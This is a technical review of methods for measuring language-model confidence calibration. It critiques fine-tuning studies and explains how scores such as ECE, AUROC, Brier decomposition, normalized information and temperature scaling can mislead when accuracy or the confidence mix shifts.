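An open question such as "What is the capital of France?" does not ask the model to choose between two categories, so there is no d′ to divide meta-d′ by. The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* worked around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two categories and the confidence level as the response. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so they measure nearly the same thing and their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining differences between models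 mostly reflect the relative spread of confidence among right and wrong answers, which had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratio.

Earlier results that used the ratio on open questions need rechecking. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer the same 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one of which stores the weights less precisely. The ratio for arts questions was 0.61 in the less precise format and 1.54 in the other. When the four subject areas were ranked by ratio, the rankings from the two formats had a correlation of zero. AUROC ranked the subjects identically in both formats.

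The paper concludes that the number format changes d′ and therefore the ratio. But the average ratio over the four subjects was 0.95 in one format and 1.06 in the other, as we would also expect if the ratio were scattering around 1. Cacioli had also used the ratio to choose science questions for fine-tuning, because science had the lowest ratio in an earlier test, but meta-d′ for science did not improve.

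### Measuring information about correctness

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* now uses a measure that doesn't need two categories. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for an accuracy of a is:

H = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

It is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.47 bits at 90%. The normalized version is:

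normalized information = (H before seeing confidence − average H after seeing it) / H before seeing it

One of Dayan's examples is a person who judged which way a pattern was tilted:

| Confidence | Trials | Right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 | 415 | 0.093 bits |
| Low | 578 | 440 | 0.793 bits |
| All trials | 998 | 855 | 0.593 bits |

Weighted by the number of trials, the entropy left after seeing the confidence rating is about 0.50 bits, so the rating removed about 16% of the uncertainty.

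The measure doesn't depend on the numerical values of the confidence levels. A model that gave 10% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would get a perfect score of 1, so the measure can't detect overconfidence or underconfidence. As with ECE, the score tends to rise with the number of confidence levels, and chance inflates it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* corrects for chance by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracting the information that remains.

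Researchers disagree about whether Dayan's measure suits tasks with many possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* cites Fitousi's *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) to support using it for such tasks, but Fitousi writes that it does not readily apply to them and proposes a more general measure. Dayan's formula needs only right-or-wrong grades and confidence values, so anyone can compute it for open questions, but evidence about how it behaves on them is missing.

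### Whether normalized information still depends on accuracy

Dividing by the entropy of correctness gives the measure a maximum of 1 at any accuracy, but does not make it independent of accuracy. Vuorre and Metcalfe explain why with two students who take a ten-question test with four options per question. Both know exactly which answers they know, and they guess the rest. Student A knows two answers and guesses two more correctly. Student B knows six and guesses one more. If each student gives high confidence to known answers and low confidence to guesses, the scores are:

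| | Answers known | Answers right | AUROC | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Student B | 6 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

B's normalized information is almost twice A's, even though both judge their own knowledge perfectly. Neither can tell which of its guesses will be right, and A guesses more often.

Dayan found the same dependence for an ideal observer in two-choice tasks. The observer's normalized information is about 0.06 at 69% accuracy and about 0.19 at 84%. If fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy by this much on a two-choice task, the measure could triple even though the model's confidence used all the available evidence before and after.

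Open questions reduce the problem because lucky guesses are rarer. In an experiment by Vuorre and Metcalfe, 100 people answered 120 general-knowledge questions, choosing between two options on some and typing an answer on the others. The rank correlation between a person's accuracy and a measure equivalent to AUROC was 0.28 with two options and 0.12 with typed answers, and the typed-answer correlation was not statistically significant. The same people also had a higher average AUROC with typed answers, about 0.85 compared with about 0.69 with two options.

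A language model can still answer an open question correctly by chance. If it gives two answers a probability of 50% each and samples one, its confidence is the same whether or not it picks the right one. Tuning that sharpens the distribution would make such cases rarer, which could change both AUROC and normalized information.

The temperature results in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* are the closest to a direct test on open questions. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell, but normalized information varied by less than 0.03 in the three tuned models. In the base Llama model it varied by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. So the measure evidently doesn't simply follow accuracy on these questions. But a higher temperature also changes which answers the model gives and how much luck affects whether they're correct, so the results can't show how the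 measure would respond if fine-tuning changed only what the model knows.

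## Fine-tuning on ordinary task data

Fine-tuning a model for one task is meant to raise its accuracy on that task, and higher accuracy will usually lower ECE even if the model's confidence stays the same. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Llama 3 8B on Winogrande, a test in which the model decides which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence. After training on 580 examples, the model had an accuracy of 78.0% and an ECE of 0.205, compared with 84.5% and 0.148 after training on 2,258 examples.

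With the larger training set, ECE was 0.057 lower and accuracy was 0.065 higher. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence was at most 98.5% with the smaller set and 99.3% with the larger one. Both versions of the model may have assigned nearly 100% confidence to every answer, in which case ECE fell because the second version was right more often.

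### Examples the model already knew

To find out which training examples cause this overconfidence, Wang and colleagues sorted them with SliCK, an existing method that tests the model on each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. The model answers by greedy decoding and also gives 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5. An example counts as known if every greedy answer is right, and as unknown if the model never gets it right. Wang and colleagues left out the rest and built six training sets of equal size, in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the examples were known.

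They trained Llama 3 8B on six sets drawn from OpenBookQA, a collection of school science questions. ECE rose with the share of known examples, and replacing a fifth of the unknown examples with known ones was enough to raise it. ECE also rose this way on two benchmarks not used in training. Accuracy followed no regular trend across the six sets, so it can't explain the pattern in ECE. Three other models gave similar results, as did updating all of Llama's weights instead of using LoRA.

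The paper also plots accuracy and confidence during training. When the model was trained only on known examples, its accuracy on the OpenBookQA test levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept climbing, which widened the gap between them. When it was trained only on unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known examples had a mean confidence above 85% on its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown examples.

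The authors conclude that prior knowledge causes overconfidence and new knowledge improves calibration. But the sorting itself could produce part of the effect, because it selects examples by whether the model was right. Suppose training could change only the model's confidence c in the option it already prefers. If a share k of the training examples is known and the rest are unknown, the average loss is, up to a constant:

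−k ln c − (1 − k) ln(1 − c)

The average training loss is lowest when the model's confidence in its preferred option equals the share of training questions on which that option is right. A training set in which the preferred option is always right therefore pushes confidence towards 100%, regardless of how accurate the model is on the test questions.

This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, calibration would be best when the share of known examples matched test accuracy, but the all-unknown set did best. The model evidently learned new answers from the unknown examples too. Calling those examples "new knowledge" is imprecise, though. A model guessing at random among four options would miss the right one 16 times in a row only 1% of the time, so most unknown multiple-choice examples are probably questions where the model strongly favored a wrong option. This objection is weaker for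 the open-ended medical questions, which showed the same trend.

Removing known examples does not reliably improve calibration. In the study, deleting a quarter of them from the ordinary training sets improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

### A penalty for known examples

Wang and colleagues propose CogCalib, which keeps the known examples but adds a penalty to their usual loss to discourage high confidence. One version uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct answer to all the alternatives. During training, CogCalib treats an example as known if the model already gives the correct answer a probability above a threshold, and it updates the threshold as training proceeds. On multiple-choice data, this quick test agreed with the sorting method about 99% of the time.

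The table compares ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B with the label-smoothing version. The last column is the upper limit on mean confidence.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% → 85.6% | 0.112 → 0.025 | 0.960 → 0.881 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% → 81.6% | 0.165 → 0.048 | 0.979 → 0.864 |
| Winogrande, 580 examples | 78.0% → 80.1% | 0.205 → 0.089 | 0.985 → 0.890 |
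| Winogrande, 2,258 examples | 84.5% → 84.5% | 0.148 → 0.041 | 0.993 → 0.886 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 90.1% → 90.2% | 0.095 → 0.020 | 0.996 → 0.921 |

Accuracy rose by at most 2.1 points, while ECE fell by 0.075 to 0.117, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE must have come from changes in the confidence values. In the paper, ECE for this model fell by an average of 57% across all tasks.

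The size of the improvement may depend on how closely the smoothing target happens to match the model's accuracy. The setting used here gives the correct answer a target probability of about 90%. ECE was lowest on BoolQ, where accuracy was also about 90%, and higher on each dataset with lower accuracy. The models trained on OpenBookQA also answered psychology questions from MMLU, where ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 73%. ECE on those questions was 0.148 with label smoothing, which is better than the 0.234 from ordinary fine-tuning but much worse than the 0.025 on OpenBookQA itself.

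The method also reduced ECE in three other models, although the paper's figures for Mistral-7B on unfamiliar subjects are identical to those for Llama 2 13B and can't count as separate evidence. A bigger limitation is that the results tables omit the models before fine-tuning, so they show that CogCalib gives better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning but not whether ordinary fine-tuning made calibration worse.

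### Task data as a cure for overconfidence

In another study from the same year, ordinary task data had the opposite effect. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) start from what they call preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, a model trained on such comparisons may give the preferred response 95% of the two responses' combined probability. The researchers argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Reward training can cause the same sharpening in repeated samples.

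They fine-tuned four chat models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA (medical exam questions), and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources. The first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model to predict the correct letter. An explicit calibration term made little difference here and was left out of the reported runs, so CFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on task data. The second, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the question, and adds a term that pulls confidence towards the accuracy of answers with similar confidence. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, measured on the chosen option.

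| Model | Before | After CFT | After RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu version | 62.3%, 0.195 | 64.1%, 0.024 | 83.4%, 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4%, 0.142 | 44.8%, 0.038 | 60.2%, 0.047 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1%, 0.156 | 66.1%, 0.054 | 85.1%, 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3%, 0.201 | 65.1%, 0.065 | 83.0%, 0.098 |

CFT lowered ECE by much more than it raised accuracy. In the Llama model, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.171. If that model was overconfident throughout before CFT, its mean confidence fell from 81.8% to at most 66.5%. Higher accuracy could explain at most 0.04 of the 0.101 fall in ECE in OLMo 2, and a smaller share of the fall in the other models.

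CFT also lowered ECE in every model on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. Accuracy alone could explain Vicuna's result, since its accuracy rose by 9.4 points and its ECE fell by only 0.052, but it can't explain the drops in ECE for the other three models.

With RCFT, by contrast, accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points and ECE fell by only 0.06 to 0.11. An overconfident model's ECE could fall that much from the accuracy gain alone, without any change in its confidence. The accuracy gains are also puzzling, because RCFT was about 15 to 19 points more accurate than CFT on the 2,000 test questions but at most 0.2 points better on ARC-Challenge. The authors attribute the gains to knowledge learned from the questions, but overlap between the training and test questions would produce the same pattern.

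The calibration term in RCFT seems to have achieved little. When it was added to the Llama model, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 83.4% and ECE went from 0.088 to 0.090. The term probably lowered confidence by about as much as accuracy fell. ECE also hardly changed in OLMo 2 and Mistral, and only Vicuna's improved clearly.

These experiments show that supervised training on task data can correct overconfidence, but they don't establish that preference collapse caused it. Xiao and colleagues treat Vicuna as a model trained with RLHF, yet they describe it only as fine-tuned on user-shared conversations. Preference training may not have contributed to that model's overconfidence.

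It is still unclear why similar training left Wang and colleagues' models nearly certain. One possible reason is that Xiao and colleagues' models got only 43% to 63% of the questions right before fine-tuning, so many of their training examples contradicted the option the model preferred. Another is that the learning rate was 12 times higher in Wang and colleagues' LoRA runs, which may have led to more overfitting. The studies also used different starting models and datasets, and neither varied these factors separately.

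### Does calibration have an accuracy limit?

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with a theory based on a critical threshold, a*, which is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in the calibratable regime, where training can remove all calibration error without reducing accuracy, while models above it are in the non-calibratable regime, where some error must remain.

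To get bounds on ECE, they measure how far a model's probabilities are from those of the ideal model. With k answer options, the target calibration error (TCE) is:

TCE = average over questions of (1/k) × Σ |p*_j − p_j|

Here p*_j is the ideal model's probability for option j and p_j is the actual model's. The theory uses a version of ECE that bins each option's probability separately and averages over the options, and this version can't exceed TCE. For a model with accuracy a, the paper gives the range:

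0 ≤ ECE ≤ TCE ≤ 2 × |a* − a|

Above the threshold, ECE must also be greater than zero. The paper illustrates the regimes with a threshold of 60%, which gives these ranges:

| Accuracy | Regime | Stated range for ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Calibratable | 0 to 0.40 |
| 50% | Calibratable | 0 to 0.20 |
| 60% | At the threshold | 0 |
| 70% | Non-calibratable | Above 0, up to 0.20 |

The upper limits don't apply to every model. The theorem proves only that, for each accuracy, some model stays within the limit. At 60% accuracy the limit is zero, but a model that is certain of every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40 on its chosen answers. If ECE is calculated option by option, as in the paper, the model's ECE on four-option questions is 0.20 when its choices and errors are spread evenly across the options. Such models belong to the paper's third group, described there as poorly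 trained and easy to fix.

The lower limit has a more serious problem. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on four-option questions, whichever letter it chooses, and its errors are spread evenly over the other options. We can replace its probabilities with 85% for the chosen option and 5% for each of the others. Its answers and accuracy stay the same, but its ECE is now zero. The threshold therefore can't be 60%, because this model is perfectly calibrated and more accurate than that.

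The same replacement works for any model if, for each letter the model chooses, we use the observed frequency with which each answer is correct. The theorems assume that a model can represent any probability distribution, including these frequencies. The most accurate calibrated model is therefore as accurate as any model can be, and no model lies above the threshold.

Real networks are more limited, and a particular training method may well reduce calibration while improving accuracy. The method would be responsible for that loss, and adjusting the confidence values afterwards could still correct it. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the threshold for a real architecture, so the theory can't predict which models will be hard to calibrate. RCFT's higher ECE may simply be due to overfitting.

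### Fine-tuning on Arabic and testing in other languages

Task fine-tuning can also make a model's probabilities less concentrated. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used LoRA to train seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension examples in six Arabic dialects. Before and after training, they tested each model on four-option questions in Amharic, Hebrew, Maltese, Japanese, Korean and French, using the same prompt format.

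They measured the entropy of the four answer probabilities, which ranges from 0 bits for certainty to 2 bits for an equal split. They also recorded the average probability of the correct answer, because entropy doesn't depend on which option is correct. If a model gives one option 85% and each of the others 5%, the entropy is always 0.85 bits, but the correct answer's probability is 85% if the favoured option is right and 5% if it's wrong. The table gives averages over the six languages.

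| Model | Accuracy | Change in entropy (bits) | Change in probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% → 78.8% | −0.34 | +0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% → 80.5% | −0.63 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 76.0% → 76.8% | −0.19 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% → 84.0% | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% → 90.5% | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% → 75.2% | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8% → 74.2% | +0.42 | −0.01 |

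After fine-tuning, the two GPT-OSS models gave more probability to the correct answers. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the probabilities spread out, but accuracy barely improved and the correct answer's average probability hardly changed. Haj Ahmed and colleagues say that this model was already calibrated and that fine-tuning spread out its probabilities.

The paper reports no ECE, though, and the model was badly calibrated in at least one language before fine-tuning. On the Amharic questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average gap in probability between its top two options fell by 0.43, so it must have been at least 0.43 before training. With four options, a gap that large requires a mean confidence of at least 57%. Accuracy was 37%, so the model was overconfident by at least 20 points, and spreading out its probabilities probably improved its calibration. In French, where accuracy was about 90%, a similar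 spread could have made the model underconfident, but entropy rose by only 0.11 bits.

The average probability a model gives the correct answer also doesn't measure calibration. Like a reward for right answers, this average is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely option, so it favours overconfidence.

The test was also small, with the same 100 questions translated into every language. The 95% interval for Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average change in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.4 points. Ten-bin ECE would not have been very useful for a single language, because a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy could score about 0.12 by chance on 100 evenly spread answers.

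### Instruction data tested in many languages

A much larger multilingual study does report ECE, though its training data is for general instruction-following. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on three instruction datasets, and tested them on about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages. They computed confidence from the options' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. ECE rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, on average over the languages. These five show the range:

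| Model and training data | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 43.1% → 44.0% | 1.59 → 1.14 | 0.023 → 0.162 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 1.59 → 1.35 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 35.4% → 34.8% | 1.86 → 1.25 | 0.041 → 0.192 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 1.86 → 1.47 | 0.041 → 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 1.79 → 0.95 | 0.051 → 0.317 |

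The Llama results separate confidence from accuracy most clearly. Accuracy changed by less than a point, so it could account for no more than 0.01 of the rise in ECE. The paper doesn't tabulate mean confidence, but the fall in entropy also suggests that the probabilities became more concentrated. The rise in ECE was smaller than the change in accuracy in only two of the nine combinations, Mistral with Tulu 3 and Mistral with OpenHermes. Adding label smoothing to the Gemma run in the table lowered its ECE from 0.317 to 0.044 and its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

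On a second benchmark, with up to ten options per question, Mistral's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 31.2% after training on Tulu 3, and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.129. If the base model was overconfident throughout, the gain in accuracy alone should have lowered ECE by about 0.07. ECE fell by only 0.02, and entropy fell too, so confidence probably also rose, offsetting part of the effect of higher accuracy on ECE.

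Huang and colleagues write that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language, but their detailed results include exceptions. After training on OpenHermes, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.060 to 0.043 in Arabic, from 0.070 to 0.042 in Bengali and from 0.057 to 0.043 in Persian. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points in these languages, which could explain most or all of the improvement in Arabic and Persian, but only about half of it in Bengali.

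## Comparisons that isolate a change in calibration

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives every answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%. Its answers at 90% are right 80% of the time, and its answers at 60% are right 40% of the time. Fine-tuning changes neither rate, but the model now gives 90% to 900 answers instead of 500.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 90% confidence | 500, of which 400 right | 900, of which 720 right |
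| Answers at 60% confidence | 500, of which 200 right | 100, of which 40 right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 76% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.181 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.60 |

ECE and the Brier score improve, AUROC gets worse, and the calibration curve doesn't change. These results are compatible because they answer different questions about the model's confidence. For someone who uses the model on this task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 15 points to 11. For someone interpreting a 90% rating, answers with that rating are still correct 80% of the time. Someone who relies on low confidence to catch mistakes is worse off, because 300 of the 400 wrong answers used to be rated 60%, and now only 60 of 240 are.

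### Holding the confidence mix fixed

To find out whether the curve moved, we can compute ECE for both versions with the same weights:

fixed-mix ECE = Σ w_b × |acc_b − conf_b|

The accuracy at each confidence level is measured separately for each version, but both versions use the same weights w_b, taken from a single mix. With the original 500/500 mix, the score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15 both before and after tuning. With the 900/100 mix, it is 0.11 both times. The choice of mix changes the score, but if the curve is unchanged, the difference between the scores before and after tuning is always zero. A perfectly calibrated model also scores zero under any weights, which is not true when researchers reweight answers by whether they were right.

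The test does detect when a model becomes more confident without good reason. Suppose tuning had left every answer unchanged but raised the confidence of 400 typical answers from 60% to 90%. Of the 900 answers then at 90%, 400 + 160 = 560 would be right, so accuracy at that level would drop from 80% to 62%. Fixed-mix ECE would rise from 0.15 to 0.24.

A change in the mix of confidence levels can also hide worsening calibration. If accuracy at 90% confidence had fallen from 80% to 76%, raw ECE would still have dropped slightly, from 0.150 to 0.146, because few answers remain at the badly calibrated 60% level. Fixed-mix ECE would have risen to 0.17.

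The main drawback of the 500/500 mix is a noisier score. After tuning, only 100 answers have 60% confidence, so their accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. The mix raises their weight from 0.1 in raw ECE to 0.5, which roughly doubles the standard error of the whole score, from 0.013 to 0.025. If the tuned model never gave 60%, the researcher could compare the two versions only at confidence values they both use.

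Equal bin weights may not hold the mix of confidence levels fixed if the bins are wide. In the bin from 80% to 100%, for example, a base model's answers might mostly be at 82% and the tuned model's mostly at 98%. Using one bin per value avoids this for stated confidence, while token probabilities need narrow bins or a smoothed curve. If the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks at one confidence level and grows at another, the weights determine which version gets the better score, so it's best to publish the accuracy at each level as well.

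### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes the same ingredients, but algebra can separate them. In a group of answers with confidence c and accuracy a, the average squared error is:

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the confidence were exactly right. Averaged over groups, the second term equals A(1 − A) minus the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy A. This gives:

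Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ w_b (c_b − a_b)²
- resolution = Σ w_b (a_b − A)²
- uncertainty = A(1 − A)

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more between confidence levels. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), Sanders introduced a two-part decomposition in 1963, Murphy introduced a three-part one in 1973, and Bröcker extended the idea in 2009 to all proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities and include log loss.

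| | Before | After | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.025 | 0.013 | −0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0.014 | +0.026 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.182 | −0.058 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.181 | −0.044 |

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, and its drop is larger than the improvement in the Brier score. Reliability still depends on the mix, and with the 500/500 weights it would be 0.025 both times. Resolution depends on both accuracy and the mix. Dividing it by uncertainty doesn't help, because the ratio also falls by half, from 0.17 to 0.08.

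Berta and colleagues treat uncertainty as a constant, which is correct for the classifiers they study because an image's true class is the same whichever model classifies it. When the outcome is whether the model's own answer is right, fine-tuning changes the outcome too. Uncertainty then stays constant only if both versions of the model assign confidence to the same answers, or to every option of a multiple-choice question.

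The split is exact when all the answers in each group have the same confidence. Otherwise, the variation within groups leaves a remainder. Small groups also inflate both reliability and resolution by chance.

### A measure that ignores the mix

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), a score that compares calibration curves without weighting them by the mix of predictions. CKCE is the squared distance between two mappings. The first takes a prediction and returns how often each outcome actually follows it, and the second returns the probability the model assigns to each outcome. The kernel is a function that sets how similar two predictions must be for data about one to inform the estimate for the other.

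If only identical predictions count as similar, each mapping is a table with one column per confidence level, and CKCE is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. For the example:

| Confidence | Predicted right / wrong | Actual right / wrong | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.08 |

The total is 0.10 before and after tuning, because the number of answers at each level doesn't enter the sum. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic have a toy example with the same two gaps, and it also gives 0.1 for every mix. (Their formula for ECE in that example swaps the two groups' shares, which doesn't affect the point.)

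The researchers tested how consistently CKCE ranks models. Three neural image classifiers and a forecaster that always gives each of ten classes a 10% probability made predictions on 10,000 photos. CKCE, ECE and an older kernel measure all ranked the four the same way on the full set. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 500 photos. CKCE reproduced the full ranking in 700 of the samples, while the older kernel measure failed to do so in nearly half.

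One simulation kept the relation between inputs and outcomes fixed and changed only which inputs were common. CKCE stayed roughly constant, with some scatter, while ECE varied clearly. A second test changed the brightness of 1,000 photos by up to 50% in either direction, and the same one of two classifiers had the lower CKCE throughout. This result is weaker evidence because the true calibration error at each brightness is unknown. The calibration curve was expected to stay stable, but there was no way to confirm that it did.

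On finite data, the CKCE estimate depends more on the mix than the definition of CKCE implies. The estimator has a regularization term that shrinks each gap towards zero, most strongly where there are few answers. With the exact-match kernel from the toy example, a group with share w of the answers keeps w / (w + λ) of its gap. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic set λ to n^(−1/4), which is 0.178 for 1,000 answers. The 60% group therefore keeps 74% of its gap before tuning and 36% after. The estimated CKCE falls by 55%, from 0.054 to 0.024, while ECE falls by only 27%.

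Their experiments use a smoother kernel, which lets neighbouring predictions share data, so the distortion may be smaller there. But they didn't test language models, and stated confidence often takes only a few widely spaced values. A plain table of accuracy at each confidence value is easier to check and involves fewer choices.

### A near-zero ECE from a constant

Even an accurate measure of the calibration curve can improve when a model discards information. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) demonstrates this with a deliberately trivial method called mean replacement. The method measures a model's accuracy on held-out data and uses that number as the confidence for every prediction. The predictions stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

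They applied it to a widely used image classifier, using 10,000 photos for fitting and 40,000 for testing. They compared it with temperature scaling, the standard correction.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

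Mean replacement is by far the best method if judged only by ECE and accuracy, even though it assigns the same confidence to every photo. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers reported only these two scores or focused mostly on them. They recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule as well, and note that AUROC would also reveal this problem. However, part of the increase in log loss in their table comes not from the constant confidence but from spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, which discards information about which of those classes were more likely.

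Mean replacement doesn't always worsen a proper score by much. In the worked example, it would raise the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.240 before tuning, but only from 0.181 to 0.182 after tuning. AUROC would drop to 0.5 in both cases.

Training can lower ECE without making a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with three reinforcement learning methods that reward accurate stated confidence as well as right answers. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, while AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models were moving their usual confidence values closer to their average accuracy. The decline in AUROC didn't carry over to separate mathematics benchmarks, where one of the methods, RLCR, raised average AUROC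 from 0.72 to 0.82.

Results for the DCPO training method show why researchers need several scores. On DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions, a model trained with DCPO had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.59. Another version, which first went through an extra stage of confidence training, had an ECE of 0.136 and an AUROC of 0.76. The first version also had the better Brier score, 0.133 against 0.165. The second version was right 80.4% of the time, so a constant confidence of 80.4% would have given it a better Brier score, 0.157. Yet its confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the first version's did. A correction fitted on held-out questions might fix the scale of those values, but no rescaling can fix the first version's poor ranking.

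### Refitting a temperature before and after tuning

Fitting a correction to each version of the model is a direct way to separate scale from order. Guo and colleagues' temperature scaling adjusts a model's option probabilities as a sampling temperature does, using the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. The most likely option stays the most likely, so accuracy can't change.

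To compare two versions, the researcher fits a separate temperature for each on the same held-out questions and scores both on new ones. Suppose a base model is well calibrated at T = 1 and its tuned version needs T = 2.5. On two-way questions, this tuning turns a confidence of 60% into 73% and one of 90% into 99.6%. If the two versions have the same ECE, log loss and AUROC after temperature scaling, tuning only made the probabilities too extreme. The raw probabilities would still mislead a user, but they retain the information about which answers are likely to be right, and a developer can correct them with one parameter.

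Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration by using the same temperature, 2.5, on three evaluations. If tuning had distorted calibration differently for each kind of question, each evaluation would probably have needed its own temperature. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

Kadavath and colleagues report calibration curves for this model but not AUROC, so the tuned model may also have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a temperature removes the difference in ECE but the tuned model's AUROC is still lower at similar accuracy, tuning did more than rescale the model's confidence. On two-way questions, a temperature can't change AUROC because it preserves the order of the confidence values. With more options, it can reorder them slightly, because each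 rescaled value also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.

Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration part of a proper score equals the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. The remaining loss is the refinement error, which is uncertainty minus resolution. In practice, they estimate it as the loss after temperature scaling. In an image classifier they followed through training, calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different times, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss did not have the lowest value of either. The choice of when to stop fine-tuning can therefore affect how much of the loss is miscalibration.

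The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the correction works. In the worked example, answers at 60% confidence are right 40% of the time. If we treat right and wrong as two outcomes, a temperature can lower 60% towards 50% but not below it. The best temperature is a compromise between the two confidence levels. Before tuning, it removes only about three fifths of the calibration error, measured in log loss. The best temperature also depends on the share of answers at each confidence level. It is 1.81 before tuning and 1.61 after, even though the calibration curve is the same, so a change in the fitted temperature does not prove that calibration changed.

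Multiplying the odds by 4/9, a different one-number correction, fits the example exactly. It turns 90% (odds of 9 to 1) into 80% (4 to 1), and 60% (3 to 2) into 40% (2 to 3). The same multiplier works before and after tuning because the curve hasn't moved. The safest approach is to fit both a multiplier and a temperature, then check that the corrected curve is close to the diagonal before comparing the fitted values.

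*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) applied this kind of correction to human judgment, using a before-and-after design that researchers could copy for language models. In the study, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and judged the probability that each cell was cancerous, before and after seeing an AI system's predictions. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw more extreme ones, and a third saw only the predicted category. Half the cells were cancerous in every phase, so uncertainty stayed at 0.25.

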